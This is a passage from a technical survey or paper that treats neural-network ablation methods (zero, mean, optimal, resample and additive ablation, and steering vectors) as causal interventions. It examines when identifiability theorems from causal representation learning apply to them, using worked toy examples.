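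Asiaee derives a formula for the best constant from a local approximation to the loss. Let $a_s$ be the activation on input $s$, and let $g_s$ and $h_s$ be the slope and curvature of the loss as the activation moves away from $a_s$. The approximation gives

$$c^* \approx \frac{\sum_s h_s a_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s},$$

provided the curvatures add up to a positive number. If all the slopes are zero and all the curvatures are equal, this is the mean. The best constant is also the mean if the activation affects the network's final scores linearly and the loss is the squared change in those scores.

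The approximation can be poor for large edits. At the toy site, where the activation is 1, 2 or 6 and the rest of the network squares it, the slopes are zero and the curvatures are proportional to $a_s^2$. The formula gives $225/41$, or about 5.5, but the true optimum is about 3.7. The mean squared error is 251 at the optimum, 273 at the mean, 438 at zero and 521 at 5.5, so the formula's value does worse here than zero ablation. Replacing a 1 with 5.5 is too large a change to predict from the slope and curvature at 1.

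Asiaee found that fitting the best constant for each neuron separately and then inserting all the constants at once can fail badly, because the best constant for one neuron depends on what has been done to the others. Refitting the constants jointly reduced the problem.

### Which variable the constant replaces

An attention layer runs its heads in parallel, places their outputs side by side, and multiplies the result by an output matrix that mixes them. Zeroing one head's block before this multiplication is a hard intervention on that head. Zeroing a block of the layer's final output, an easy mistake to make in code, is also a hard intervention, but on numbers to which every head contributes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two methods on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The head effects they measured were almost uncorrelated (0.057),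 and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

The target of an ablation can also be a direction in activation space. To project out a direction $r$, a vector of length 1, a researcher replaces the activation vector $a$ with

$$a' = a - (r\cdot a)\,r.$$

In a rotated basis whose first axis is $r$, the first coordinate of $a$ is $r\cdot a$. The formula sets that coordinate to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so projecting out a direction is zero ablation of one rotated coordinate. Adding $mr$ to the result, where $m$ is the average of $r\cdot a$, gives mean ablation. Conversely, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes editing a single neuron as the special case of editing along a direction where the direction lies along that neuron's axis.

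In the running example, projecting out $r=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ sets both neurons to $(x_1+x_2)/2$. This is the earlier edit that sets $z_2$ to 0 and keeps $z_1$, so it is a hard intervention on one concept.

It works because $z_1$ and $z_2$ move the neurons along perpendicular directions, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Suppose instead that $x_1=z_1+z_2$ and $x_2=z_2$, so that $z_1$ moves the neurons along $(1,0)$ and $z_2$ moves them along $(1,1)$. Projecting out $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ leaves $(z_1/2,\,-z_1/2)$. In terms of the concepts, this keeps $z_1$ but sets $z_2$ to $-z_1/2$, which still depends on the input. Projecting out $(0,1)$, the direction used to read $z_2$, sets $z_2$ to 0 but changes $z_1$ to $z_1+z_2$. Both projections are hard interventions on a rotated coordinate, but neither is a hard intervention on $z_2$ alone. Subtracting $x_2$ from both neurons would set $z_2$ to 0 without changing $z_1$,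 but finding this edit requires knowing both $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$.

When researchers compute a separate mean for each group of inputs, the inserted value is constant only within a group. *Thinking Sparks!* uses a separate reference mean for each head and each position in the text, and other researchers average within a class of prompts. If the toy inputs with activations 1 and 2 belong to one class and the input with 6 to another, class means insert 1.5, 1.5 and 6, so the later layers still receive information about the class. The edit is $do(z=c)$ only within one class, so to use a theorem about fixed values, a researcher would have to treat each group as a separate dataset.

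### How a constant identifies a variable

Ahuja and colleagues prove that data with one latent variable held at a fixed value can be enough to recover that variable. Their theorem uses one ordinary dataset and one in which the variable, $z_i$, always equals a constant $z^*$. The analyst does not need to know $z^*$ or which variable the intervention targeted.

The mixing function $f$ has to be a polynomial of some finite degree $p$, such as $z_1^2+3z_1z_2$ for one of the observations. If $d$ is the number of latent variables and $n$ the number of observed values, one can write $f$ as an $n$-row matrix of coefficients times the list of all products of latent variables up to degree $p$. This matrix must have full column rank, which means that no column is a combination of the others. The condition guarantees that $f$ is injective, and it requires at least as many observed values as there are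 products:

$$n \ge \binom{p+d}{d}.$$

The analyst trains an encoder, which maps observations to learned variables $\hat z$, and a polynomial decoder of degree $p$, which maps them back. Perfect reconstruction alone implies that $\hat z=Az+c$ for an invertible matrix $A$ and a constant vector $c$. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate this with a single latent variable and polynomials of degree two. Both $\hat z$ and $\hat z^2$ must be polynomials in $z$ of degree at most two, because the decoder's output has to match the true decoder's output. If $\hat z$ contained a $z^2$ term, $\hat z^2$ would contain a $z^4$ term, so $\hat z$ can only be linear in $z$.

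The intervention then singles out one variable. The analyst requires some learned coordinate $\hat z_k$ to have the same value throughout the interventional dataset. From the first step, this coordinate has the form

$$\hat z_k = e z_i + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j z_j + b.$$

On the interventional data, both $\hat z_k$ and $z_i$ are constant, so the sum must be constant too. But the other latent variables still vary. If one of them, $z_j$, changes by a small amount $\theta$ while the rest stay fixed, the sum changes by $\theta a_j$, so $a_j$ must be $0$. The same argument applies to every $j$, which leaves $\hat z_k=ez_i+b$, the target up to shift and scale.

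In the running example the mixing is already linear, so only the last step is necessary. Any linear combination of the observations is

$$\alpha x_1+\beta x_2=(\alpha+\beta)z_1+(\alpha-\beta)z_2.$$

When $z_2$ is fixed and $z_1$ varies, this is constant only if $\alpha+\beta=0$, so $x_1-x_2$ is the only constant combination, up to scale. It equals $2z_2$ in ordinary data and is always 10 under $do(z_2=5)$. A second dataset with $z_1$ fixed would single out $x_1+x_2$ in the same way.

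Ahuja and colleagues find the constant coordinate by fitting a linear map, without an intercept, to output an arbitrary fixed number on the interventional data. This does not work when the intervention sets the coordinate to zero. With a target of 1, the fit under $do(z_2=5)$ gives $0.1(x_1-x_2)$. Under $do(z_2=0)$, both observations equal $z_1$, so no linear combination of them always equals 1. The theorem still holds, but the analyst would have to look for a combination with zero variance instead.

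In their experiments with polynomial mixing, Ahuja and colleagues fixed each latent variable at 2. They measured recovery by the average correlation between true and recovered variables, scored out of 100. Reconstruction alone scored about 60 to 80, and adding the constancy requirement raised the scores to between 95 and 100. With ten latent variables and degree three, the rank condition requires at least 286 observed values. The experiments had 200 and still scored 97 or higher, so the method can work somewhat beyond the conditions of the proof.

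### What the theorem allows and what it needs

The proof hardly depends on how the other latent variables behave, so they may cause one another, form loops, or share hidden causes. Ahuja and colleagues' conditions also cover values fixed by selecting data instead of intervening, for example by keeping only the ordinary images with a certain background colour.

This tolerance is useful for neural networks, where activations in the same layer usually share causes. In the earlier example of two neurons with a shared input, zeroing $a$ leaves $b$ with a variance of 2, whereas selecting inputs on which $a$ is 0 gives $b$ a variance of 3/2. The theorem applies in both cases, because $b$ still varies while $a$ does not. But it recovers only the variables, so the causal relations between them must be found by another method.

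The other latent variables must vary freely, meaning that their values fill some region of $(d-1)$-dimensional space. A finite set of prompts cannot fill a region, but the step that uses the constant only requires the differences between data points to span all $d-1$ directions. This weaker condition can still fail if one latent variable is an exact function of the others.

The rank condition is a more serious obstacle. If every activation in the edited layer counts as a latent variable and the observations are the activations of a later layer of the same width, then $n=d$, which is too few observed values for any polynomial of degree two or more. Ahuja and colleagues also prove a version for sparse polynomials, which have few non-zero terms, but it still needs more observed values than latent variables. The theorem is therefore better suited to a small number of latent variables that drive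 many activations, for example when prompts follow a template and only a few things change. Even then the degree has to stay low, because with ten latent variables and degree four the original condition requires 1,001 observed values.

As with any edit, the researcher has to look for new evidence in a later layer, and would use the constant coordinate there to identify which combination of activations carries the ablated value.

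Researchers often ablate many components at once, but Ahuja and colleagues' theorem fixes one variable at a time. In *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023) prove a result for several fixed variables when the mixing is linear. In their example, $z_1$ causes $z_2$, and both cause $z_3$. Each of three datasets fixes a different pair of variables. Only one true variable varies in each dataset, but every mixture in the example varies in all three datasets because it contains all three variables. Bing and colleagues prove that any learned representation with as few varying coordinates, on average, as the true one must match it up to order and scale, apart from possible duplicates. The equations between the latent variables can take any form.

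The condition on the interventions is easy to check for ablations. For every pair of variables, some dataset must fix the first and leave the second free. If a researcher always ablates two heads together, then whenever either head is constant, so is every combination of the two, and the data cannot separate them.

### Mixing functions that are not polynomials

For a general smooth mixing function, one fixed value is not enough. The requirement that $\hat z_k$ be constant applies only where $z_i=z^*$, and elsewhere the learned variable can mix in the others. Take two latent variables and let

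$$\hat z_2 = z_2 + 0.1\,\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi z_2}{2}\right)\sin z_1.$$

The added term is zero when $z_2$ is 0, 2 or 4, so $\hat z_2$ is constant under zero ablation and under hard interventions that set $z_2$ to 2 or 4. For any fixed $z_1$, $\hat z_2$ increases with $z_2$, so $(z_1,\hat z_2)$ contains all the information in the original pair and permits perfect reconstruction. An analyst with data from $do(z_2=0)$, $do(z_2=2)$ and $do(z_2=4)$ could therefore accept $\hat z_2$ as the recovered variable, although it depends on $z_1$ at $z_2=1$, where it equals $1+0.1\sin z_1$.

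Using more fixed values limits the size of such errors. At each fixed value, $\hat z_i$ does not respond to the other latent variables. If the second derivatives of the learned map are at most $L$, its response is at most $L\delta$ at a distance $\delta$ from the nearest fixed value. Ahuja and colleagues use this argument to prove approximate recovery, up to an invertible rescaling, when the fixed values are dense enough over the variable's whole range.

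Their bound assumes that the values are drawn at random. For uniform draws from a range of length 10, it requires 117 values to ensure, with 95% probability, that every point in the range is within 1 of a drawn value. A researcher who can choose the values needs only five, evenly spaced.

Ahuja and colleagues tested this on their pictures of two balls, varying the number of fixed values per coordinate and the relation between the balls. The scores are average correlations, as before.

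| Fixed values per coordinate | Independent coordinates | Linear causal model | Nonlinear causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2 | 42.7 | 34.9 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 65.2 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 83.6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 88.1 | 85.5 | 81.9 |
| 9 | 87.5 | 84.8 | 81.1 |

Most of the gain comes by the fifth value, and every score stays below 90. With polynomial mixing, a single value was enough to score at least 95.

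Buchholz and colleagues show that setting latent variables to constants can fail to identify them even when the analyst knows much more about them. Their main results cover normally distributed latent variables with linear causal equations and almost any smooth, injective mixing, but exclude deterministic hard interventions. They justify this exclusion with a counterexample that has two independent standard normal variables and three datasets: one without an intervention, one under $do(z_1=0)$ and one under $do(z_2=0)$. The latent values in the two interventional datasets all lie on the axes of the latent plane.

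We can stir the plane inside one quadrant without touching a strip along the axes. The stirring follows a flow with no sources or sinks, with the speed at each point divided by the normal density there. Points move faster where there are fewer of them, so as much probability enters any small region as leaves it. The stirring therefore moves many individual points but leaves the overall density unchanged.

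The stirring defines a map $h$. The stirred variables $h(z)$ have the same distribution as $z$ in all three datasets, because the stirring preserves the distribution of the ordinary data and doesn't move points on the axes. An analyst therefore can't tell whether the latent variables are $z$, mixed by $f$, or $h(z)$, mixed by a function that undoes the stirring and then applies $f$. Since $h$ is not linear, the data do not identify the latent variables even up to a linear map.

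This cannot happen if the mixing is linear, because a linear map that leaves both axes in place leaves the whole plane in place. With nonlinear mixing, using more constants helps only in part. Each constant adds a line that the stirring must avoid, but any finite number of lines leaves gaps, and the same construction works inside a gap. As the gaps shrink, points can move less far, which is consistent with the approximate guarantee of Ahuja and colleagues.

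Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but Buchholz and colleagues explain that this isn't enough to extend the polynomial theorem to neural networks, even approximately. If an incorrect mixing function fits the data as well as the true mixing $f$, polynomials can approximate both. The theorem rules out two polynomials that fit exactly equally well, but not two whose fits are so close that no realistic dataset could distinguish them. Limiting the degree can help if the true mixing needs a lower degree than the incorrect ones. Ahuja and colleagues prove an approximate version for mixings close to a polynomial of a given degree, under further conditions that include a wide range for the latent variables. Whether the layers of a trained network meet such conditions is an open question.

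### Constants have no density

Many other identifiability proofs cannot handle interventions that set a latent variable to a constant, because they compare probability densities. Von Kügelgen and colleagues, for example, assume that every distribution has a density. With two latent variables, the support under $do(z_2=c)$ is a line, which has no area, so the distribution has no density over the plane of latent values.

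The proof by Buchholz and colleagues compares the logarithms of the densities with and without the intervention. For normal variables the difference is a quadratic function of the latent variables, whose shape reveals the target and its parents. In the running example, replace $z_2$ with a fresh normal draw of mean $c$ and variance $v$. The difference is

$$-\tfrac12\ln v-\frac{(z_2-c)^2}{2v}+\frac{(z_2-z_1)^2}{2}.$$

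The last term contains the dependence on $z_1$ that the intervention removed. As $v$ shrinks towards 0, the expression grows without limit at $z_2=c$ and falls without limit everywhere else, so there is no quadratic function at $v=0$.

Adding a little random noise to the constant would formally avoid the problem by making the intervention stochastic. The theorem's condition on the type of intervention would then hold, however little noise is added. But if the noise has standard deviation 0.1, nearly all the inserted values lie within 0.3 of the constant. A distortion one unit from the constant, which is ten standard deviations, would almost never show up in the interventional data. The proof would rule it out given the exact distributions, but an analyst with a finite sample would be little better off than with the constant alone.

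These proofs are limited because they require a density, which a coordinate held constant does not have. Ahuja and colleagues, and Bing and colleagues, instead use the fact that the coordinate never varies, which makes it easy to recognise.

### Three constants at one site

Applying zero, mean and optimal ablation to the same site produces three datasets, in which the same variable is fixed at three different values. If the mixing is a polynomial of the required kind, the theorem identifies the variable up to shift and scale from any one of them. Because the researcher knows the constants, a second dataset can determine the shift and scale, and the third can test the result. Suppose the mean is 3, and a learned coordinate is 1 under zero ablation and 7 under mean ablation. Then $\hat z=2z+1$, so if the optimal constant is 3.7, the coordinate should be 8.4 under optimal ablation. Any other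 value would mean that one of the assumptions is false.

If the mixing is only smooth, intervening at three values constrains the learned variable at three points. In the image experiment, three values gave scores between 65 and 74. Zero, mean and optimal ablation may score lower, because their constants were not chosen to cover the activation's range. Zero and the mean are the same if the activation averages to zero, and by Asiaee's formula, the optimal constant can equal the mean. At the toy site, the constants are 0, 3 and 3.7, which leaves a gap between 3.7 and 6. Evenly spaced constants would be better for identification, although the rest of the network may not process all of them normally.

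Setting one site to different constants fixes the same latent variable each time. Every other latent variable needs an intervention that holds it constant while the first is free to vary.

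## Resample ablation as a stochastic hard intervention

Resample ablation inserts a value that varies from run to run rather than a constant. If the activation at a site had a density before the ablation, it still has one afterward, so theorems that exclude constants may apply.

Let $h(U)$ be the activation at the site and $g(U)$ any activations that the network computes before it, including its parents. Resampling inserts $h(U')$, where the input $U'$ has the same distribution as $U$ and is independent of it. For any sets of values $A$ and $B$,

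$$P(h(U')\in A,\ g(U)\in B)=P(h(U')\in A)\,P(g(U)\in B)=P(h(U)\in A)\,P(g(U)\in B).$$

The first equality holds because the two inputs are independent, and the second because they have the same distribution. The inserted value is therefore independent of the parents, as a hard intervention requires, and it follows the activation's original distribution. The network then uses the inserted value to compute everything downstream as usual. Resampling thus replaces $p(z_i\mid z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$ with the marginal density $p(z_i)$.

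In the running example, $z_1=2+e_1$ and $z_2=2+e_1+e_2$. Resampling replaces $z_2$ with $2+e_1'+e_2'$, which still has mean 2 and variance 2 but shares no noise with $z_1$. The covariance matrix changes from $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ to $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$.

The inserted activation is independent of the original only if the draw ignores the current input. Drawing only from inputs that match the current one in some respect would leave part of the dependence in place. Preventing an input from receiving its own activation also creates some dependence. At the toy site with activations 1, 2 and 6, the third input could then receive only 1 or 2, and the correlation between original and inserted values would be −1/2. With $N$ inputs the correlation is $-1/(N-1)$, which is negligible when $N$ is a few thousand.

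A single patch from one chosen input is one draw from $p(z_i)$. It can show what happens on that pair of inputs, but the theorems concern the distribution of the observations over many draws. If a researcher patches every input from the same reference input, as Li and Janson also describe, the inserted value is a constant and the intervention is deterministic. A stochastic hard intervention needs a fresh draw for each run. The researcher also has to record the later activations, because an average change in loss gives little information about their distribution. Squires and colleagues used between 2,500 and 250,000 samples in their simulations.

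### What the theorems guarantee

The strongest results for stochastic hard interventions differ mainly in what they assume about the causal equations and the mixing function. They all assume that each interventional dataset comes from intervening on one latent variable, and that every latent variable is intervened on in at least one dataset.

| Result | Causal equations | Mixing | Data | Recovery, apart from order |
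|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear | ordinary data, one intervention per variable | up to scale |
| Varici and colleagues, linear mixing | any form, under a condition on the interventions | linear | ordinary data, one per variable | up to scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | linear, normal noise | smooth, injective | ordinary data, one per variable | up to scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | any smooth form | smooth, injective | ordinary data, one per variable | up to smooth rescaling |
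| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | any smooth form | smooth, injective | two per variable, in known pairs | up to smooth rescaling |
| Varici and colleagues, general mixing | any smooth form | smooth, injective | ordinary data, two per variable, pairs unknown | up to smooth rescaling |

All six also recover the causal graph, up to the labels of the variables.

Squires and colleagues' result uses only covariances, so the noise need not be normal. For linear mixing, Varici and colleagues drop the linear causal equations and instead require that the intervention change the slope of the log density differently along the target and along each of its parents. Hard interventions always meet this condition if each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise. The earlier *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023)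 required the causal equations to be sufficiently nonlinear.

Resampling fits the setting of Buchholz and colleagues. If the latent variables follow a linear model with normal noise, each one is normally distributed, and so are values drawn from its own distribution.

The theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues assume no particular form for either part, but they require densities that are positive everywhere, a known number of latent variables, and faithfulness, which means that the data contain only the independences that the graph implies. With more than two variables, they also require two different hard interventions on each variable, and the analyst must know which two datasets share a target. Varici and colleagues assume neither faithfulness nor knowledge of which datasets share a target.

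Known pairs are a strong requirement. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that knowing which single-variable interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets, up to the order of the variables. Ablations meet this requirement automatically if each ablated site corresponds to one latent variable, because the researcher chose the site.

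When variables are recovered only up to a smooth rescaling, resampling a variable works better than setting it to a constant. For example, if the analyst recovers $z_2+z_2^3$ instead of $z_2$, setting the variable to its mean is a different intervention in each coordinate, but drawing a value from its own distribution is the same intervention in both.

von Kügelgen and colleagues use a similar invariance to measure the strength of an arrow. They replace the parent's value, only where it enters the child's equation, with an independent copy, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the new distribution, which is the average log ratio of the two densities. Every representation that meets their guarantee gives the same number. In the running example $z_2$ has only one parent, so this is equivalent to resampling $z_2$, and the strength is $\tfrac12\ln 2$, or about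 0.35.

### Reading the variables off the precision matrices

The precision matrix is a sum with one term per equation, and an intervention replaces one term. Resampling $z_2$ removes the term for $z_2-z_1$ and adds one for $z_2$ alone, so the new precision matrix minus the old one is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

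This matrix has rank 2 because neither row is a multiple of the other. Squires and colleagues prove that the same holds for any hard intervention on a variable with parents in a linear model. If the target has no parents, both the old and new terms involve only the target, so the difference has rank 1.

The analyst sees only $x$, but a linear mixing function does not change these ranks. They therefore reveal which datasets have a parentless target. Suppose that a hard intervention on $z_1$ raises its variance from 1 to 3. In the observations $x_1=z_1+z_2$ and $x_2=z_1-z_2$, the precision matrix then changes by

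$$-\tfrac16\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both rows are multiples of $(1,1)$, so the target must be $x_1+x_2$ up to scale, and indeed $x_1+x_2=2z_1$.

The analyst then recovers the other variable from the dataset with $z_2$ resampled, where the observations have covariance matrix $\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}$. A hard intervention makes its target independent of every variable that is not a descendant, so the analyst looks for a combination $\alpha x_1+\beta x_2$ that is uncorrelated with $x_1+x_2$. Their covariance is $2\alpha+2\beta$, which is zero only for multiples of $x_1-x_2=2z_2$. Varici and colleagues use zero covariances in this way in the last stage of their algorithm for linear mixing. After a soft intervention, $z_2$ would still depend on $z_1$, so the analyst could not use this step.

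With nonlinear mixing, the precision matrix of $x$ no longer has this structure. Buchholz and colleagues compare log densities instead. The density of $x$ is the density of $z$ times a factor that describes how $f$ stretches space, and this factor cancels when one divides the density under an intervention by the ordinary density. For the resampled $z_2$,

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{resampled}}(x)}{p_{\text{ordinary}}(x)}=\tfrac12(z_1-2)^2-(z_1-2)(z_2-2)+\tfrac14(z_2-2)^2-\tfrac12\ln2.$$

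Apart from the constant, this is $-\tfrac12$ times the quadratic form of the matrix above. An analyst can estimate the left side without knowing $f$ by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. Each dataset gives a function of $x$ that must become a quadratic of rank 1 or 2 when the analyst undoes the mixing correctly. With an intervention on every variable, these requirements determine $f$ up to a linear map, which the argument for the linear-mixing case then handles.

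Buchholz and colleagues built an algorithm on such classifiers. In simulations with 5 or 10 latent variables and nonlinear mixing, the recovered variables had average correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 with the true ones. However, the interventions in these simulations also changed the target's mean. Without that change, the theorem still holds, but the algorithm often fails to find the best fit. Ordinary resampling does not change the target's mean, so it falls into this harder case.

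### Resampling a variable without parents

Resampling $z_1$ replaces $2+e_1$ with $2+e_1'$, and the network then computes $z_2=2+e_1'+e_2$. This pair has exactly the same joint distribution as the original pair. The observations also keep their distribution, so the new dataset is just a second sample of ordinary data, and it cannot help the analyst find $z_1$. (The individual runs do change, and before-and-after pairs of the same run are a stronger kind of evidence with theorems of their own.)

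The theorems rule this case out, sometimes in an easily missed clause. Buchholz and colleagues require an intervention on a parentless variable to change its mean or variance, and Varici and colleagues require the target's new density to differ from the old one. Squires and colleagues state that the precision matrices differ by a matrix of rank 1 for a parentless target. This tacitly assumes that the target's variance changes, but resampling leaves it unchanged, so the rank is 0.

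Every causal graph without loops has at least one parentless variable, so ordinary resampling of every latent variable never fully satisfies the assumptions of these theorems. The algorithm of Squires and colleagues cannot start, because its first step is to find a difference of rank 1, and resampling produces only ranks 0 and 2.

In the running example, an analyst who knows that the replacement came from the variable's own distribution can still recover both latent variables up to scale. Resampling $z_2$ changes the variance of $\alpha z_1+\beta z_2$ from $\alpha^2+2\beta^2+2\alpha\beta$ to $\alpha^2+2\beta^2$, so the variance stays the same only if $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero. The analyst can therefore search for combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ whose variance doesn't change, and will find only $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, which are multiples of the latent variables. This method is specific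 to two variables, because with three or more, infinitely many combinations can keep the same variance.

What the analyst cannot learn is the direction of the arrow. Consider the model

$$z_2=2+e_2',\qquad z_1=1+\tfrac12z_2+e_1',$$

where $e_2'$ now has variance 2 and $e_1'$ has variance 1/2. It produces the same means and covariances as the running example, but here $z_2$ causes $z_1$. Resampling $z_2$ now changes nothing, and resampling $z_1$ gives the covariance matrix with 1 and 2 on the diagonal. The two models predict the same collection of datasets and disagree only about which dataset had which target. A researcher who knows the targets can choose between them, since the variable whose resampling changes nothing is the one without parents.

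von Kügelgen and colleagues exclude such swapped targets with what they call a genericity condition. For $z_1\to z_2$, let $r$ be the density of $z_2$ under its intervention divided by its ordinary density given $z_1$:

$$r(z_1,z_2)=\frac{q(z_2)}{p(z_2\mid z_1)}.$$

There must be some continuous function $\varphi$ for which the average of $\varphi(r)$ differs between the ordinary data and the data with an intervention on $z_1$. This condition is said to hold unless the distributions have been tuned to one another, which is what resampling does. If the intervention on $z_1$ leaves the joint distribution unchanged, the two averages are equal for every $\varphi$, so the condition fails.

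The two-variable theorem also requires that the ratio of the new density to the old one never have zero slope along the target variable. For the resampled $z_1$ the ratio is 1 everywhere, so its slope is always zero. Ordinary resampling of $z_2$ also violates the condition, though usually less seriously. If the slope were never zero, it would have the same sign everywhere, because it is continuous. The inverse ratio, $p(z_2\mid z_1)/p(z_2)$, would then either rise with $z_2$ for every $z_1$ or fall for every $z_1$. Its average over $z_1$ would do the same, but that average is always 1.

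In the running example, only the failure for $z_1$ matters. The slope for $z_2$ is zero only on the line $z_2=2z_1-2$, which has no area, and Varici and colleagues allow exceptions of this size in their version of the condition. The experiments of von Kügelgen and colleagues also suggest that requiring a nonzero slope everywhere is stricter than necessary. They used linear equations with normal noise, for which the slope is always zero somewhere, and models with the correct graph and targets still recovered the latent variables approximately.

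### A second reference distribution

Drawing the replacement from a different set of inputs solves this problem. If $z_1$ has mean 4 on another collection of texts, inserting its values from those texts is a hard intervention that changes its distribution. The inputs that receive the replacement should still come from the original collection, because otherwise the distributions of the other latent variables would change too.

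When the theorems require two hard interventions on each variable, resample ablation needs two sets of inputs with different distributions. Resampling a site twice from the same inputs produces two datasets with the same distribution, however many draws each contains, and so does resampling from two random halves of one corpus. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) counts the reference distribution among the choices that ablation studies often leave implicit. Studies that aim for identification have to state it, because it determines whether two resample ablations are two interventions or one.

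Two different reference distributions also make the proof much simpler. Suppose that one dataset draws $z_2$ from its own distribution, with mean 2 and variance 2, and another draws it from texts on which it is normal with mean 5 and variance 2. Neither density contains the dependence on $z_1$, and all other factors are the same in both datasets and cancel. What remains is

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{second}}(x)}{p_{\text{first}}(x)}=\tfrac32z_2-\tfrac{21}{4}.$$

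The ratio depends only on $z_2$, whatever the mixing function. A classifier that outputs the true log odds between the two datasets therefore recovers $z_2$ up to shift and scale. For other pairs of densities, the log odds are some function of $z_2$, and they determine $z_2$ if that function always increases or always decreases.

Varici and colleagues show that, when the analyst knows the pairs, this method needs ordinary data only to recover the graph, not the latent variables. To apply it to a network, a researcher could resample one site from two collections of texts and train the classifier on the activations of a later layer.

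### Checking the premises in a network

Resampling can expose shared causes, which all of these theorems assume are absent. The earlier neurons $a$ and $b$ share the input $u_1$ and have covariance 1, and resampling either one reduces the covariance to 0. In a loop-free model of two variables with independent noises, one variable has no parents, and resampling it must leave the joint distribution unchanged. Resampling either $a$ or $b$ changes their joint distribution, so no such model fits them.

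The same happens with any two dependent activations in one layer, because editing one doesn't change the other. The check can succeed for activations in different layers. The researcher resamples the earlier activation, lets the network recompute the later one, and compares their joint distribution with the original. If the distributions differ, the two activations share information by some other route, unless the earlier one has parents in the model.

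Resampling a single neuron, like zeroing one, can also change several concepts at once, which violates the premise of a single target. If a researcher resamples $x_2$ in the running example and keeps $x_1$, the concepts end up with covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac32&1\\1&\tfrac32\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both variances have changed, and the concepts are still dependent. In linear models with more than two variables, the precision matrices can sometimes show that an edit had more than one target. An intervention on one variable changes the precision matrix by a matrix of rank at most 2, so a higher rank rules out a single target. With only two variables, the rank can never exceed 2, so this test cannot detect a second target.

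Resampled values have a density only if the neuron's original activations do. Many networks set negative activations to zero, so a neuron may be exactly 0 on a large share of inputs, and the distributions of its original and resampled values then both have a spike at 0. The nonparametric theorems require a density, and they also require every combination of latent values to be possible in ordinary data. Under that assumption, an independent draw never creates a new combination, but in a trained network it easily can.

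## Adding a vector or noise as a shift intervention

Zero, mean and resample ablation all discard the original activation. Additive ablation keeps it in the sum, so the edited value still depends on whatever the network computed it from. Adding a fixed number $s$ and a random draw $\varepsilon$ to the second variable of the running example gives

$$z_2 = z_1 + (e_2 + s + \varepsilon).$$

The weight on $z_1$ has not changed, and the added terms are in the brackets with the noise. Adding a fixed number changes the mean of the noise, while adding a random draw that has mean zero and is independent of everything else changes only its variance and perhaps its shape. For a variable with parents, both are pure noise interventions as Buchholz and colleagues define them.

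Multiplying the shift $s$ by a fresh standard normal draw in each run turns it into added noise with variance $s^2$. Buchholz and colleagues use this substitution in a proof to treat shifts as changes in variance.

The classification assumes that the noise term is additive in the original equation. If the equation were $z_2 = z_1e_2$, adding $s$ to $z_2$ would require changing $e_2$ by $s/z_1$, which depends on the parent. The edit would still be a soft shift intervention, but no longer a pure noise intervention.

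### Which variable the vector shifts

Researchers usually add a vector to a whole layer. Let $x_1=z_1+z_2$ and $x_2=z_1-z_2$ be the neurons again. Adding $s_1$ in the equation for $z_1$ and $s_2$ in the equation for $z_2$ moves the neurons by

$$(2s_1+s_2,\; -s_2),$$

because $z_2$ inherits the change in $z_1$. An added vector is therefore a shift of one variable only if it is a multiple of $(1,0)$, for $z_1$, or of $(1,-1)$, for $z_2$.

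Adding the vector $(3,3)$ raises $z_1$ by 3 and leaves $z_2$ unchanged. In the causal model, this amounts to two shifts: 3 on $z_1$, and −3 on $z_2$ to cancel the rise it would inherit from $z_1$. A shift of 3 on $z_1$ alone would also raise $z_2$ and move the neurons by $(6,0)$. Adding $(3,3)$ therefore suits someone who wants to change one concept and hold the other fixed, but imitating a change in $z_1$ earlier in the network requires $(6,0)$.

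Steering vectors are vectors that researchers add to change a model's behaviour. The most common method subtracts the mean activation over texts without some property from the mean over texts with it. If the texts with the property came from the others by a shift of 3 on $z_1$, this would give $(6,0)$. More often, researchers collect texts that already differ. Suppose they select texts so that $z_2$ is 3 higher on average. Because the two variables are correlated, $z_1$ is also 1.5 higher, and the vector is $(4.5,-1.5)$. Adding it applies a shift of 1.5 to each variable, although the researchers selected on only one.

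Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, argue that mean-difference vectors are generally composites of this sort. They cite a "happiness" vector that made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias that made age bias worse. To address this, they pair each activation from the first set with its nearest neighbour from the second, subtract, and train a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds its input from a few learned directions at a time) on the differences. Removing some of the resulting components from a mean-difference vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. They used language models to judge what the components meant, and they do not claim to have disentangled them in the strict sense of identifiability theory.

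### Where the noise goes in

Where noise is added also matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes causal tracing as three runs. The first is an ordinary run, and the researcher saves its activations. The second adds normal noise to the embeddings of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The third repeats the second but restores one activation to its saved value.

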